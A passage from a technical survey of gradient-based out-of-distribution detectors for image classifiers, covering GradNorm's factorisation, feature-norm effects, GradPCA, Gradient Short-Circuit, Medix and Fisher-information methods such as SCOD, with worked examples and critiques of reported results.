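$$S_{\mathrm{BG}}(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\Big\lVert\nabla_\theta\Big(\log p_k(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\Big)\Big\rVert_1$$

Now the network would have to fit the new image while still classifying the known ones. They reasoned that if the hypothesis were right, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar images better than gradients from the last layer. They found the opposite, with an average AUROC of 78.7% for the whole network and 92.5% for the last layer.

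That gap comes entirely from the network trained on CIFAR-10. On that network, the whole-network version had an AUROC of 50.5% on house numbers and 50.2% on handwritten digits, while the last-layer version had about 92% on both. On the other four pairs of datasets, each version averaged about 93%.

A result at chance level may mean that the score failed for another reason. For example, if the ten training images had much larger gradients than the tested image, they would have outweighed its contribution. BatchGrad is therefore weak evidence against the feature-extraction hypothesis. The simpler scores don't support the hypothesis either, because using the whole network instead of the last layer raised ExGrad's average AUROC only from 92.5% to 92.6% and lowered GradNorm's from 90.6% to 89.2%.

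### Where the factorisation stops

The argument is exact for the last layer. Huang and colleagues derived it for the L1 norm, but any norm that adds up powers of the entries splits in the same way. For example, the L2 norm of the gradient is the L2 norm of the features times the L2 norm of the gaps. Including the bias only adds a feature that always equals 1. Any score calculated from this gradient can therefore be computed from $h$ and $p$ without backpropagation.

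In earlier layers, two images can have different gradients even if their final features and probabilities are the same. For one image, the gradient of a fully connected layer is still an outer product, $a\,\delta^{\top}$, where $a$ is the vector of input activations and $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. But $\delta$ also depends on the later weights and on which units are active. Convolutional layers use the same weights at many positions in the image, so their gradients are sums of outer products, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. The norms of these sums generally don't split into two factors.

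Whole-network gradients can therefore contain information that $U$ and $V$ lack. In the tests of GradNorm and ExGrad, this information helped little on average. One exception was the CIFAR-10 network tested on handwritten digits, where GradNorm's AUROC was 94.3% with the whole network, 91.3% with the last layer and 92.8% with $V$ alone. Igoe and colleagues compared only single norms, and did not test Lee and AlRegib's second classifier, which combines many norms.

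GradNorm also ignores the direction of the gradient. Features of (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have the same L1 norm, so they give the same score if the predicted probabilities are also the same. Yet the cosine of the angle between their gradients is only 0.4. Detectors that compare gradient directions can use this difference. For the last layer, they need the whole feature vector instead of just its size.

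### Why familiar images tend to have larger features

GradNorm's $U$ helps only if familiar images have larger features, and cross-entropy training gives one reason to expect this. Suppose again that doubling the features changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0). The loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct, but rises from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second is. Training therefore rewards large features when the network is right and small ones when it might be wrong. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) finds that stronger classifiers produce larger feature norms, that uncertain images still have smaller ones, and that the norm alone can detect new classes well.

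In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) consider this explanation incomplete. When they trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the features became smaller overall but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images remained. They explain the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network.

Park and colleagues write the final logits of a network without biases as $C(x)\,a$, where $a$ is a layer's activations and $C(x)$ combines the effect of all the later layers. They then replace each entry of $C(x)$ with +1 or −1 according to its sign, which gives a simpler "hidden" classifier. If the activations are (1, 2, 0) and the signs for a class are (+, +, −), that class gets a logit of 3, which equals the L1 norm of the activations and is the most any choice of signs can give. They prove that the hidden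 classifier's highest logit converges to the feature norm as the active units come to match the positive signs for the correct class.

This result supports the view that GradNorm multiplies two forms of confidence, but it doesn't explain why unfamiliar images should produce lower confidence. For that, Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory, whose assumptions may not hold for an image that the network confidently mistakes for a known class.

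Their experiments show that the effect doesn't require meaningful classes. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of labels. Even with random labels, the norm separated the training images from unfamiliar ones, but this did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images. It did carry over when images with the same label showed the same kind of object or were altered copies of one image. When every image had the same label, the network had nothing to tell apart, and the norm did not become a useful detector.

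*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) instead examines how activations change from layer to layer. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the activations of familiar inputs mostly lie along them. For example, a layer with weights (1, 0) turns the activations (2, 0) into 2, but turns the equally long (0, 2) into 0. As the researchers rotated digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 images, the activations lay further outside these directions and shrank in the later layers. The biases then dominated, and the prediction moved towards the average of the training labels. The same trend appeared in ImageNet networks tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

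Most of these altered images still show known classes, so Kang and colleagues' results mainly concern covariate shift. A detector that flags small features may therefore reject sketches of known classes. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial digits had larger activations than the originals, perhaps because the attack had aligned them with the weights. In a network that estimates age from faces, adding isolated bright and dark pixels also enlarged the activations. The predicted ages rose too, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

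The *familiarity hypothesis*, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022, gives a similar account for new classes. It holds that networks detect novelty mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses it to explain why a digit classifier gives different results for noise than for handwritten characters from other alphabets, which share strokes with digits. *DAVIS* likewise finds that most feature channels have a higher average, spread and maximum for familiar images. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that small weights in the last layer can hide information about novelty, so its detector uses the features both before and after they are multiplied by the weights.

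If an apple has enough familiar features, both $U$ and $V$ are high and GradNorm accepts it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores based on features or logits can't avoid such errors, because they measure whether features are atypical or predictions are unconfident, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

### When the difference disappears or reverses

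In some networks, unfamiliar images have larger features than familiar ones. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) plotted feature norms for a range of ImageNet networks. Photographs from NINCO, a near-OOD dataset of classes outside ImageNet, often had larger norms than ImageNet images, while noise tended to have smaller ones. Müller and Hein conclude that Park and colleagues' observation doesn't hold generally. In a network with this pattern, $U$ would help GradNorm reject noise but make it more likely to accept the unfamiliar photographs, which are the harder cases.

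Müller and Hein mainly study the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the norm in the opposite way. In many networks, it treats images with small features as familiar. When they halved the features of the NINCO images in one transformer, the detector accepted every image, and when they doubled them, it accepted none. Rescaling all features to length 1 removed much of this dependence and lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The feature norm thus helped GradNorm on one ImageNet network but mostly caused errors in the Mahalanobis detector.

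How well the norm detects out-of-distribution inputs also depends on how the network was trained and how size is measured. Using a network trained to place images of the same class close together, Park and colleagues found that the L1 norm had an AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 but only 58.0% on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues had reached 74.7% on the same ImageNet benchmark with their own network. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports nearly the reverse pattern for its own detector, which works best when it removes most of the feature magnitude on CIFAR-10 but keeps more of it on ImageNet.

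A few strong activations can have the same L1 norm as many weak ones. The features (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), for example, both have a norm of 3. Park and colleagues divide the norm by the number of active units, which gives 3 and 1. This raised AUROC from 58.0% to 92.3% on ImageNet and from 92.4% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10. The norm that worked best for Igoe and colleagues, with exponent 0.3, reverses the order, giving 3 and about 39. Familiar images may therefore activate more units in one network and fewer in another, in which case no single measure of feature size would suit both.

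Another option is to measure the norm in a different layer. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) makes artificial OOD images from the training data and picks the block of layers where the ratio between the norms of real and artificial images is largest. This avoids tuning on actual OOD images, but it assumes that the artificial images resemble the OOD images the model will later receive.

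The effect of normalisation depends on where it happens. Kang and colleagues still saw activations shrink on shifted images in networks with batch or layer normalisation between layers. Rescaling the final features to length 1, however, removes all differences in their L2 norm. GradNorm uses the L1 norm, which can still vary. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2. After this rescaling, $U$ measures only how evenly the activation is spread over the features.

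The original norm may still be available if the features were normalised only during training. *T2FNorm* (2024) trains the classifier on rescaled features, so that it can't lower its loss just by making them longer, and then calculates the detection score from features that haven't been rescaled.

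## Comparing gradient directions with those of the training data

GradNorm measures only the size of a gradient, but other detectors use its direction. The gradients of training images tend to point in only a few directions, roughly one for each class. If a large part of a new image's gradient lies outside these directions, training on that image would change the network in a way the training images did not, which suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

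Suppose a network has three weights and three classes, and the average gradients for the classes are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (−3, −3, 0). These averages lie in the plane of the first two axes. The table compares three test gradients with that plane.

| Test gradient | Length | Share of its length outside the plane |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.1) | 3.00 | 3% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 71% |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0% |

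The share of a gradient that lies outside the plane distinguishes (1, 0, 1) from the other two gradients. A threshold on length cannot, because one of them is longer than (1, 0, 1) and the other is shorter. Judged by its share outside the plane, (0.5, 0, 0) counts as familiar although it is short.

In a real network, almost all directions lie outside the familiar subspace. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has only about 7% of its length inside a given nine-dimensional subspace. But the gradients of unfamiliar images aren't random. If an apple shares features with known objects, much of its gradient may lie in the familiar subspace.

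### How GradPCA scores an image

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) finds the familiar directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It first combines the logits into a single output $f(x)$, so that each image has one gradient. The detector then works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to a chosen set of weights for the training images, and average it within each class.
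2. Subtract the overall mean gradient $\bar g$ from each class average.
3. Find the principal components of these centred averages, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
4. For a new image, compute the gradient, subtract $\bar g$ and project the result onto the subspace of the kept components. Here $\mathcal P$ denotes that projection.
5. Accept the image as familiar if the projected share of the length reaches a threshold:

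$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert \mathcal P(\nabla_\theta f(x)-\bar g)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)-\bar g\rVert}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the subspace, so a high score indicates a familiar input. The three test gradients above score 0.999, 0.707 and 1.

GradPCA treats all directions inside the subspace equally, whereas methods based on Fisher information weight them. The gradient (3, 3, 0) therefore also scores 1, although it is the exact opposite of the third class's average. GradPCA can miss an unfamiliar image whose gradient is an unusual mixture of familiar directions.

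### The neural tangent kernel

PCA on every training gradient would be too expensive. With $P$ weights and $N$ images, it requires the eigenvectors of either a $P\times P$ or an $N\times N$ matrix. The $N\times N$ matrix is the empirical *neural tangent kernel*, whose entries are the inner products of the images' gradients:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how strongly training on an image $x'$ affects the output for another image $x$. If a small training step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the output for $x'$, the output for $x$ changes by about $\eta\,\Theta(x,x')$.

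In well-trained classifiers, this effect is strong within a class and weak between classes. If we sort the images by class, the kernel is approximately a set of blocks along the diagonal. Suppose two dogs both have the gradient (2, 0) and two trucks both have (0, 2). Their kernel is

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&0&0\\4&4&0&0\\0&0&4&4\\0&0&4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The kernel for the four images has four rows but only two nonzero eigenvalues, one for each class. The two class averages therefore give the same principal directions as all four images. For CIFAR-10, using class averages replaces a kernel of 2.5 billion entries with a 10 × 10 matrix.

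The approximation discards differences between images of the same class. Seleznova and colleagues tested a version that uses the individual gradients in a batch instead of class averages. On a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, this version lowered average FPR95 from 20.2% to 3.0%, so the discarded differences may matter. The block structure also describes only familiar images, so it doesn't imply that unfamiliar images have gradients outside the subspace.

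### When a direction proves that an input is unfamiliar

Seleznova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an input outside the subspace must be OOD. They define OOD here as lying outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce.

Let $h(x)$ be any vector computed from the input, such as a gradient, and suppose that all familiar inputs give vectors in one subspace. If $h(x)$ lies outside that subspace and $h$ is continuous at $x$, then every input close enough to $x$ also gives a vector outside it. The distribution of familiar inputs therefore can't produce $x$ or anything very close to it.

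A vector outside the subspace proves that the input is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar input may also give a vector inside it. If familiar inputs span every direction that $h$ can take, the method can't detect anything. Seleznova and colleagues argue that this rules out using logits, since the familiar classes together span the whole logit space.

A second theorem allows for errors in estimating the subspace. It assumes that the true covariance matrix of the familiar vectors has rank $C$, the number of classes, and that its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is $\lambda_C$. If the estimated matrix differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$, an input is certainly OOD when

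$$\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathcal P}h(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}<1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C-\epsilon}$$

With $\lambda_C=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the limit is 0.78, so the vector (1, 0, 1), with a squared share of 0.5, would count as proven OOD. At $\epsilon=1/3$, the limit falls to zero and the theorem can't prove any input OOD.

The assumption about rank is the weak point. The gradients of real familiar images follow the block pattern only approximately, and if they vary even slightly in every direction, the true covariance matrix has full rank and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorems give a reason the method might work, but they don't guarantee that a deployed detector's decisions are correct. Seleznova and colleagues also prove that for any detector there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing.

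### GradOrth and low-dimensional gradients

GradOrth, which Behpour and colleagues introduced in 2023, projected gradients before GradPCA did. It computes the principal directions of the last layer's input features on a batch of training images, then projects a new image's loss gradient onto the subspace they span. The loss uses a uniform target, as in GradNorm. A large projection indicates that the image resembles the training data.

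Seleznova and colleagues object that nothing guarantees a match between the principal directions of features and those of gradients. For the last layer, however, the match is closer than they suggest. As with GradNorm, that layer's gradient is $h(p-u)^{\top}$, with $h$ now standing for the features. Projecting the feature side gives a matrix with the norm

$$\lVert\mathcal P h\rVert_2\,\lVert p-u\rVert_2$$

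This is GradNorm's product of feature size and confidence, with the unfamiliar part of the features removed. If the detector divides by the full gradient norm, as GradPCA does, the confidence term cancels and only $\lVert\mathcal Ph\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ remains. Both scores can be computed from the forward pass alone.

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, stores the average gradient of each class and projects every image's gradient onto the subspace that these averages span. As Seleznova and colleagues describe it, the method then trains a small extra classifier, consisting of one normalisation layer and one linear layer, on the projected gradients. The score is that classifier's energy score, so a high score again indicates a familiar image.

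Wu and colleagues use a subspace similar to GradPCA's, but they discard the part of the gradient outside it, the part whose size GradPCA measures. In the three-weight example, (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0), which removes the component that made it look unfamiliar. Their detector must therefore rely on unfamiliar images having unusual positions inside the subspace.

Seleznova and colleagues criticise this method for treating class averages as principal directions, since the averages are generally not at right angles to each other. The extra linear layer can learn to recombine the averages, which makes this less of a problem.

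### Results and the role of pretraining

Seleznova and colleagues compared these methods on networks trained only on the ID dataset and on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and then fine-tuned. They implemented GradOrth themselves because no official code was available. The table gives average AUROC in percent. "Nearest neighbours" measures the distance from an image's features to the closest training features, and "feature PCA" is an earlier detector that applies PCA to the last-layer features.

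| Detector | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 78.0 | 90.9 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 83.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.0 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Feature PCA | 91.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 74.9 | 87.4 |
| GradOrth | 79.7 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 66.1 | 90.3 |
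| Wu and colleagues | 93.2 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| GradPCA | 96.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |

GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across all the benchmarks and never failed badly, whereas most of the other detectors did on at least one network. But it was rarely the best on any one benchmark, and at least three other detectors beat its default version on each CIFAR-10 network. The unfamiliar images for the CIFAR networks were house numbers, scenes and textures, which are far-OOD. Seleznova and colleagues report that GradPCA did slightly worse when CIFAR-100 images were the unfamiliar inputs for CIFAR-10 networks.

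They conclude that pretraining determines which kind of detector works. In their account, general-purpose features arrange familiar images in a regular pattern, which helps methods that measure distance from that pattern, but they also suppress the odd behaviour that confidence-based detectors rely on. The CIFAR-10 results fit this account well, since the Mahalanobis detector improves with pretraining and the energy score gets worse.

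On ImageNet, GradPCA ranked first among the detectors on the pretrained network, but its AUROC was lower there than on the network trained from scratch (82.1% against 90.2%). Pretraining may therefore change the ranking of detectors without making detection easier. The paired networks also differ in depth or architecture, so pretraining isn't the only possible cause. And a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has been trained on many kinds of object outside the fine-tuning classes, so some "unfamiliar" images may show objects like those in its pretraining data.

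### Whether GradPCA needs gradients

By default, GradPCA uses only the weights of the last layer. The paper describes the combined output $f$ as the average or sum of the logits in some places and as the largest logit in others. Either way, computing the gradient requires no backward pass.

With the average, the derivative for the weight from feature $j$ to any class is $h_j/C$. The gradient is then just the feature vector, repeated once for each class and divided by $C$. The repetition cancels in the score, which becomes

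$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert\mathcal P_h(h-\bar h)\rVert}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean feature vector and $\mathcal P_h$ projects onto the principal components of the class-average features. This is PCA on features. The kernel also reduces to inner products of features, so its block structure means only that images of the same class have similar features.

The gradient of the largest logit contains the feature vector in the predicted class's position and zeros elsewhere. Two images with different predicted classes therefore have perpendicular gradients, even if their features are identical. The block structure comes partly from this definition, and the score is roughly the cosine between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class.

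GradPCA's lead over feature PCA in the table therefore can't come from extra information in the gradients, at least if $f$ is the average. More likely causes are that GradPCA uses class averages and keeps more of the variance, 99% compared with 90% for feature PCA. Seleznova and colleagues also argue that the high dimension of gradients makes the familiar subspace harder to imitate with adversarial images. In the averaged version, though, the extra dimensions are only copies of the features.

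An ablation on CIFAR-10 suggests that gradients from earlier layers add information. On the pretrained network, using the fourth block of layers instead of the last layer cut average FPR95 from 20.2% to 10.4%. On the network trained from scratch, using the third block cut it from 36.8% to 19.6%. However, the best block differed between the two networks, so an operator would need some way to choose it. A comparison with PCA on the activations of the same blocks would show whether the improvement comes from the gradients or just from using earlier layers. On the pretrained network, nearest neighbours on last-layer features had an FPR95 of 4.9%, lower than the block-four version.

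The reduction to features also affects how much memory GradPCA needs. For an ImageNet network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, Seleznova and colleagues estimate that the stored directions take up to 7.5 GB, although GradPCA usually keeps fewer than half of them. For CIFAR-100 the maximum is 78 MB. With averaged logits, every stored vector consists of identical copies of a shorter vector, so storing one copy would reduce the ImageNet maximum to about 8 MB.

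Preparing GradPCA took about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 90 for ImageNet on one graphics card. On the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, it processed 2,654 images per second, almost as many as the softmax score's 2,831. On the larger ImageNet network, it processed 103 per second, compared with 459 for the softmax score. The comparison is rough because GradPCA and most of the other detectors ran in different software frameworks.

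### Gradient Short-Circuit

GradPCA compares a test gradient with stored training gradients. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, instead consider gradients near a single input. They argue that the directions that raise the predicted class's logit agree with one another around a familiar image but conflict around an unfamiliar one. They also argue that the model's confidence on an unfamiliar image often depends on a few features, so removing those should lower the image's score sharply.

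Their detector takes derivatives with respect to the features $h$, not the weights:

1. Run the network and note the features, the logits and the predicted class $\hat y$.
2. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit, $\nabla_h f_{\hat y}$.
3. Set the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients to zero, which gives $h'$.
4. Estimate the new logits without running the later layers again:

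$$f(h')\approx f(h)+J_h\,(h'-h)$$

5. Compute the energy score from these logits and accept the image as familiar if it exceeds a threshold.

Here $J_h$ contains the derivatives of all logits with respect to the features. Suppose the predicted class's logit has the gradient (4, 1, 1, 1). A familiar image with features (1, 3, 3, 2) and an unfamiliar one with features (3, 0, 0, 0) both get a logit of 12. Zeroing the first feature lowers the familiar image's logit to 8 and the unfamiliar image's to 0.

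The evidence for conflicting gradients is a two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, with arrows showing the gradients. Gu and colleagues also measured how concentrated the gradients were in a network trained on ImageNet. The 50 largest components made up 26% of the total absolute gradient for ImageNet images and 41% for iNaturalist photographs. This measurement supports the idea that a few features dominate, but it doesn't test whether neighbouring gradients agree.

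If the features go straight into a linear last layer, the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to those features is that class's row of weights, which is the same for every image assigned to the class. Neither effect can therefore depend directly on whether an image is familiar. Neighbouring gradients can conflict only where the predicted class changes, and concentration can differ only because unfamiliar images are assigned to different classes. An operator could also use the weights to choose which features to remove, once for each class, without a backward pass.

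In that case the approximation in the fourth step would be exact. But Gu and colleagues measured average errors in the energy score of 0.06 for familiar images and 0.10 for unfamiliar ones. This suggests that some nonlinear step followed the features they changed, although they describe those features as coming from the penultimate layer.

The table gives their FPR95 in percent for a DenseNet. The first two columns average over six far-OOD datasets.

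| Score | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.7 | 80.1 | 89.7 |
| ODIN | 24.6 | 58.1 | 88.3 |
| Energy | 26.6 | 68.5 | 88.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 17.4 | 41.5 | 83.3 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 7.9 | 23.2 | 82.4 |

The improvement is large on far-OOD images but almost disappears on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Even so, AUROC in the last column is 77.4%, compared with 71.3% for energy.

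An ablation on CIFAR-100 tested whether the features with the largest gradients are the right ones to remove. Removing the 5% with the largest gradients gave an FPR95 of 25.8%, compared with 45.3% for a random 5% and 62.2% for the 5% with the smallest gradients. Which features are removed clearly matters, but removing them at random accounts for more than half of the improvement over the energy score. Removing features only from an earlier block worked less well than removing them just before the last layer. Splitting the 5% between the second block and these last features worked slightly better, with an FPR95 of 22.0% compared with 23.2% for the last features alone, so earlier layers may add a little information.

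Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The same CIFAR-100 setting has an FPR95 of 23.2% in the main results and 25.8% in several ablations. On ImageNet, Gradient Short-Circuit averaged 24.9% with a ResNet-50, against 62.4% for energy. But the softmax, ODIN and energy results for the ResNet-50 are identical to those for MobileNetV2. At least one set must be wrong, so the size of the ImageNet improvement is uncertain.

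When processing one image at a time, the detector took about twice as long as the softmax score, ODIN took three times as long, and a version that reran the later layers took almost four times as long. The detector used 3.3 GB of graphics memory, compared with 2.3 GB for softmax. With batches of 16 images, it took only 1.4 times as long as softmax.

### Choosing outliers from unlabelled data

Gradient directions can also help build a training set for a detector. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) starts with labelled familiar images and an unlabelled collection that mixes familiar and unfamiliar ones. It averages the gradients of the labelled images. For the unlabelled images, it computes gradients using the network's predictions as labels and takes the median of each component. It then repeatedly removes the unlabelled images whose removal brings the median closest to the labelled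 average. It treats the removed images as outliers and trains a new detector to tell them from the labelled ones, so the method is not post hoc.

The median limits the influence of a few extreme gradients. If one component has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 in five images, its median is 3 and its mean is 22. Medix compares whole vectors, so it can detect a shift in direction even when the typical length stays the same.

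With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Medix had an average FPR95 of 0.8%, compared with 3.4% for WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled mixtures. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 5.4% and 6.7%. These results aren't comparable with those of GradPCA or Gradient Short-Circuit, because Abbas and colleagues took half of each unlabelled collection from the same OOD dataset they used for testing. They also chose the algorithm's settings to maximise OOD performance.

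They prove upper bounds on how many images an ideal version of the filter would misclassify. If a share $\pi$ of the collection is unfamiliar, the bound on the fraction of familiar images wrongly removed includes the term $\pi/(1-\pi)$. At the experiments' default of $\pi=0.5$ this term is 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out the filter removing every familiar image, and the evidence for the filter in this setting comes from experiments.

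Medix uses gradients with respect to the penultimate layer's weights. Abbas and colleagues report that Medix outperformed a version that selected outliers by their softmax scores, but that comparison doesn't show whether the median of the features would have worked as well as the median of the gradients.

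## Fisher information and loss curvature

Unlike GradPCA, detectors based on Fisher information account for how strongly each gradient direction affects the predictions. When a change to a network's weights hardly affects its predictions for the training images but alters its prediction for a new one, the training data did not determine how the network should treat the new image.

### The Fisher matrix of a classifier

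For an image $x$, the Fisher information matrix of a classifier with weights $\theta$ is

$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_\theta\log p_k)(\nabla_\theta\log p_k)^{\top}$$

The sum weights each label by the probability the network assigns it, so computing the matrix doesn't require the true label. If the weights change by a small vector $d$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12 d^{\top}F_\theta d$.

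The matrix is simpler when the logits take the place of the weights. The derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to the logits is $e_k-p$, where $e_k$ has a 1 for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over the labels gives

$$F_f=\sum_k p_k\,(e_k-p)(e_k-p)^{\top}=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

The same matrix is the Hessian of the energy score with respect to the logits. At $T=1$, the first derivatives of $\log\sum_i e^{f_i}$ are the probabilities $p_i$. Differentiating again gives $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. The cross-entropy loss has the same Hessian for any label, because it equals the energy score minus the label's logit, and the second derivatives of that logit are zero.

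The trace of this matrix is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is also ExGrad's confidence term. In the two-class linear model from the first section, the trace is 0.393 at point A and 0.090 at the more confident point B.

The chain rule extends the result to the weights. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, then

$$F_\theta(x)=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J$$

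Sun derives bounds on this large matrix from the small one, along with an estimator that needs only one backward pass per batch.

### Why curvature and GradNorm have opposite signs

For the last layer alone, the gradient of $\log p_k$ is $h(e_k-p)^{\top}$, so the trace of the Fisher matrix is

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F_W=\lVert h\rVert_2^2\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

GradNorm is also the product of feature size and a function of the probabilities, but its function changes in the opposite direction. The table shows both functions for a ten-class network in which one class has a given probability and the other nine share the rest equally.

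| Confidence | GradNorm's factor, $\sum_k\lvert p_k-\tfrac1N\rvert$ | Fisher factor, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 1.78 | 0.02 |

GradNorm's factor measures how far the prediction is from uniform, while the Fisher factor measures how much a small change in the logits would alter that prediction. If a network is less confident on unfamiliar images, those images can have larger loss curvature but smaller GradNorm scores.

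As with ExGrad, larger features can reverse this pattern. The image with features (1, 2, 0) and a confidence of 0.7 has a Fisher trace of 5 × 0.48 = 2.4, while the one with features (1, 1, 0) and a confidence of 0.4 has a trace of 2 × 0.72 = 1.44.

Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, report that OOD inputs have higher sensitivity, which they measure by the trace of the Fisher matrix. The trace combines feature magnitude and output uncertainty as a product. Because this product has limitations, they then develop a score that adds signals instead. One problem with a product is that when one factor is close to zero, the other has little effect. A saturated prediction, for example, brings the trace close to zero however unusual the image's features are. In a sum, those features could still affect the score.

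The Fisher matrix can also define a distance between two predictions. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2022) use this distance in their detector, *Igeood*. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}$$

For example, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.93 apart. This distance is the length of the shortest path between the two predictions, so it measures how different the outputs are, not how much either would change if the weights changed. Igeood can also combine this distance with distances between feature distributions from several layers.

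### SCOD and the Laplace approximation

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data. A Bayesian treatment assigns each setting a probability, but computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible for a deep network. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the exact distribution with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the training loss is strongly curved, because small changes to the weights there quickly worsen the fit, and wide where the loss is flat.

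In *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) turn this into a detector called SCOD. They use the Fisher matrix averaged over $M$ training examples, $\bar F$, in place of the Hessian. With a prior variance of $\varepsilon^2$ for each weight, the Gaussian's covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\frac12\left(M\bar F+\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}I\right)^{-1}$$

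The score is $\mathrm{tr}(F_\theta(x)\,\Sigma)$, which estimates how much the prediction for $x$ would change, on average, if the weights were drawn from this Gaussian. A high score indicates an unfamiliar input.

Let $u_j$ and $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\bar F$, and factorise the new image's matrix as $F_\theta(x)=LL^{\top}$. The score then becomes

$$s(x)=\varepsilon^2\left(\lVert L\rVert_F^2-\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+1/(2M\varepsilon^2)}\lVert L^{\top}u_j\rVert_2^2\right)$$

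The first term is the image's total sensitivity to the weights, and the sum subtracts the part that lies in directions the training data determine. Suppose a model has two weights and was trained on 5,000 examples, with $\varepsilon=1$, and the training data determine only the first weight, with $\lambda_1=1$. An image with $L=(3,0)$ scores 0.0009, while one with $L=(0,1)$ scores 1, although its total sensitivity is a ninth as large.

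Unlike GradPCA, SCOD doesn't divide by the length of the gradient, so it can miss confident mistakes. As a classifier's prediction saturates, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ approaches zero and so does $L$. An image of an apple that the network confidently labels as a dog can therefore get a low score even if its gradient points in a completely unfamiliar direction.

### Sketching the matrix

Sharma and colleagues tested a DenseNet with about 7 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about 48 trillion entries. They avoid storing this matrix by using *matrix sketching*, which multiplies a large matrix by random matrices to get a much smaller one that preserves the original's main directions.

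1. For each training example, compute the factor $L$, which takes one backward pass per output.
2. Sketch $LL^{\top}$ and add the result to a running total, so that a single pass over the data is enough.
3. Recover the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $\bar F$ and their eigenvectors from the total.
4. For a new input, compute its $L$ and the score, using only those $k$ directions.

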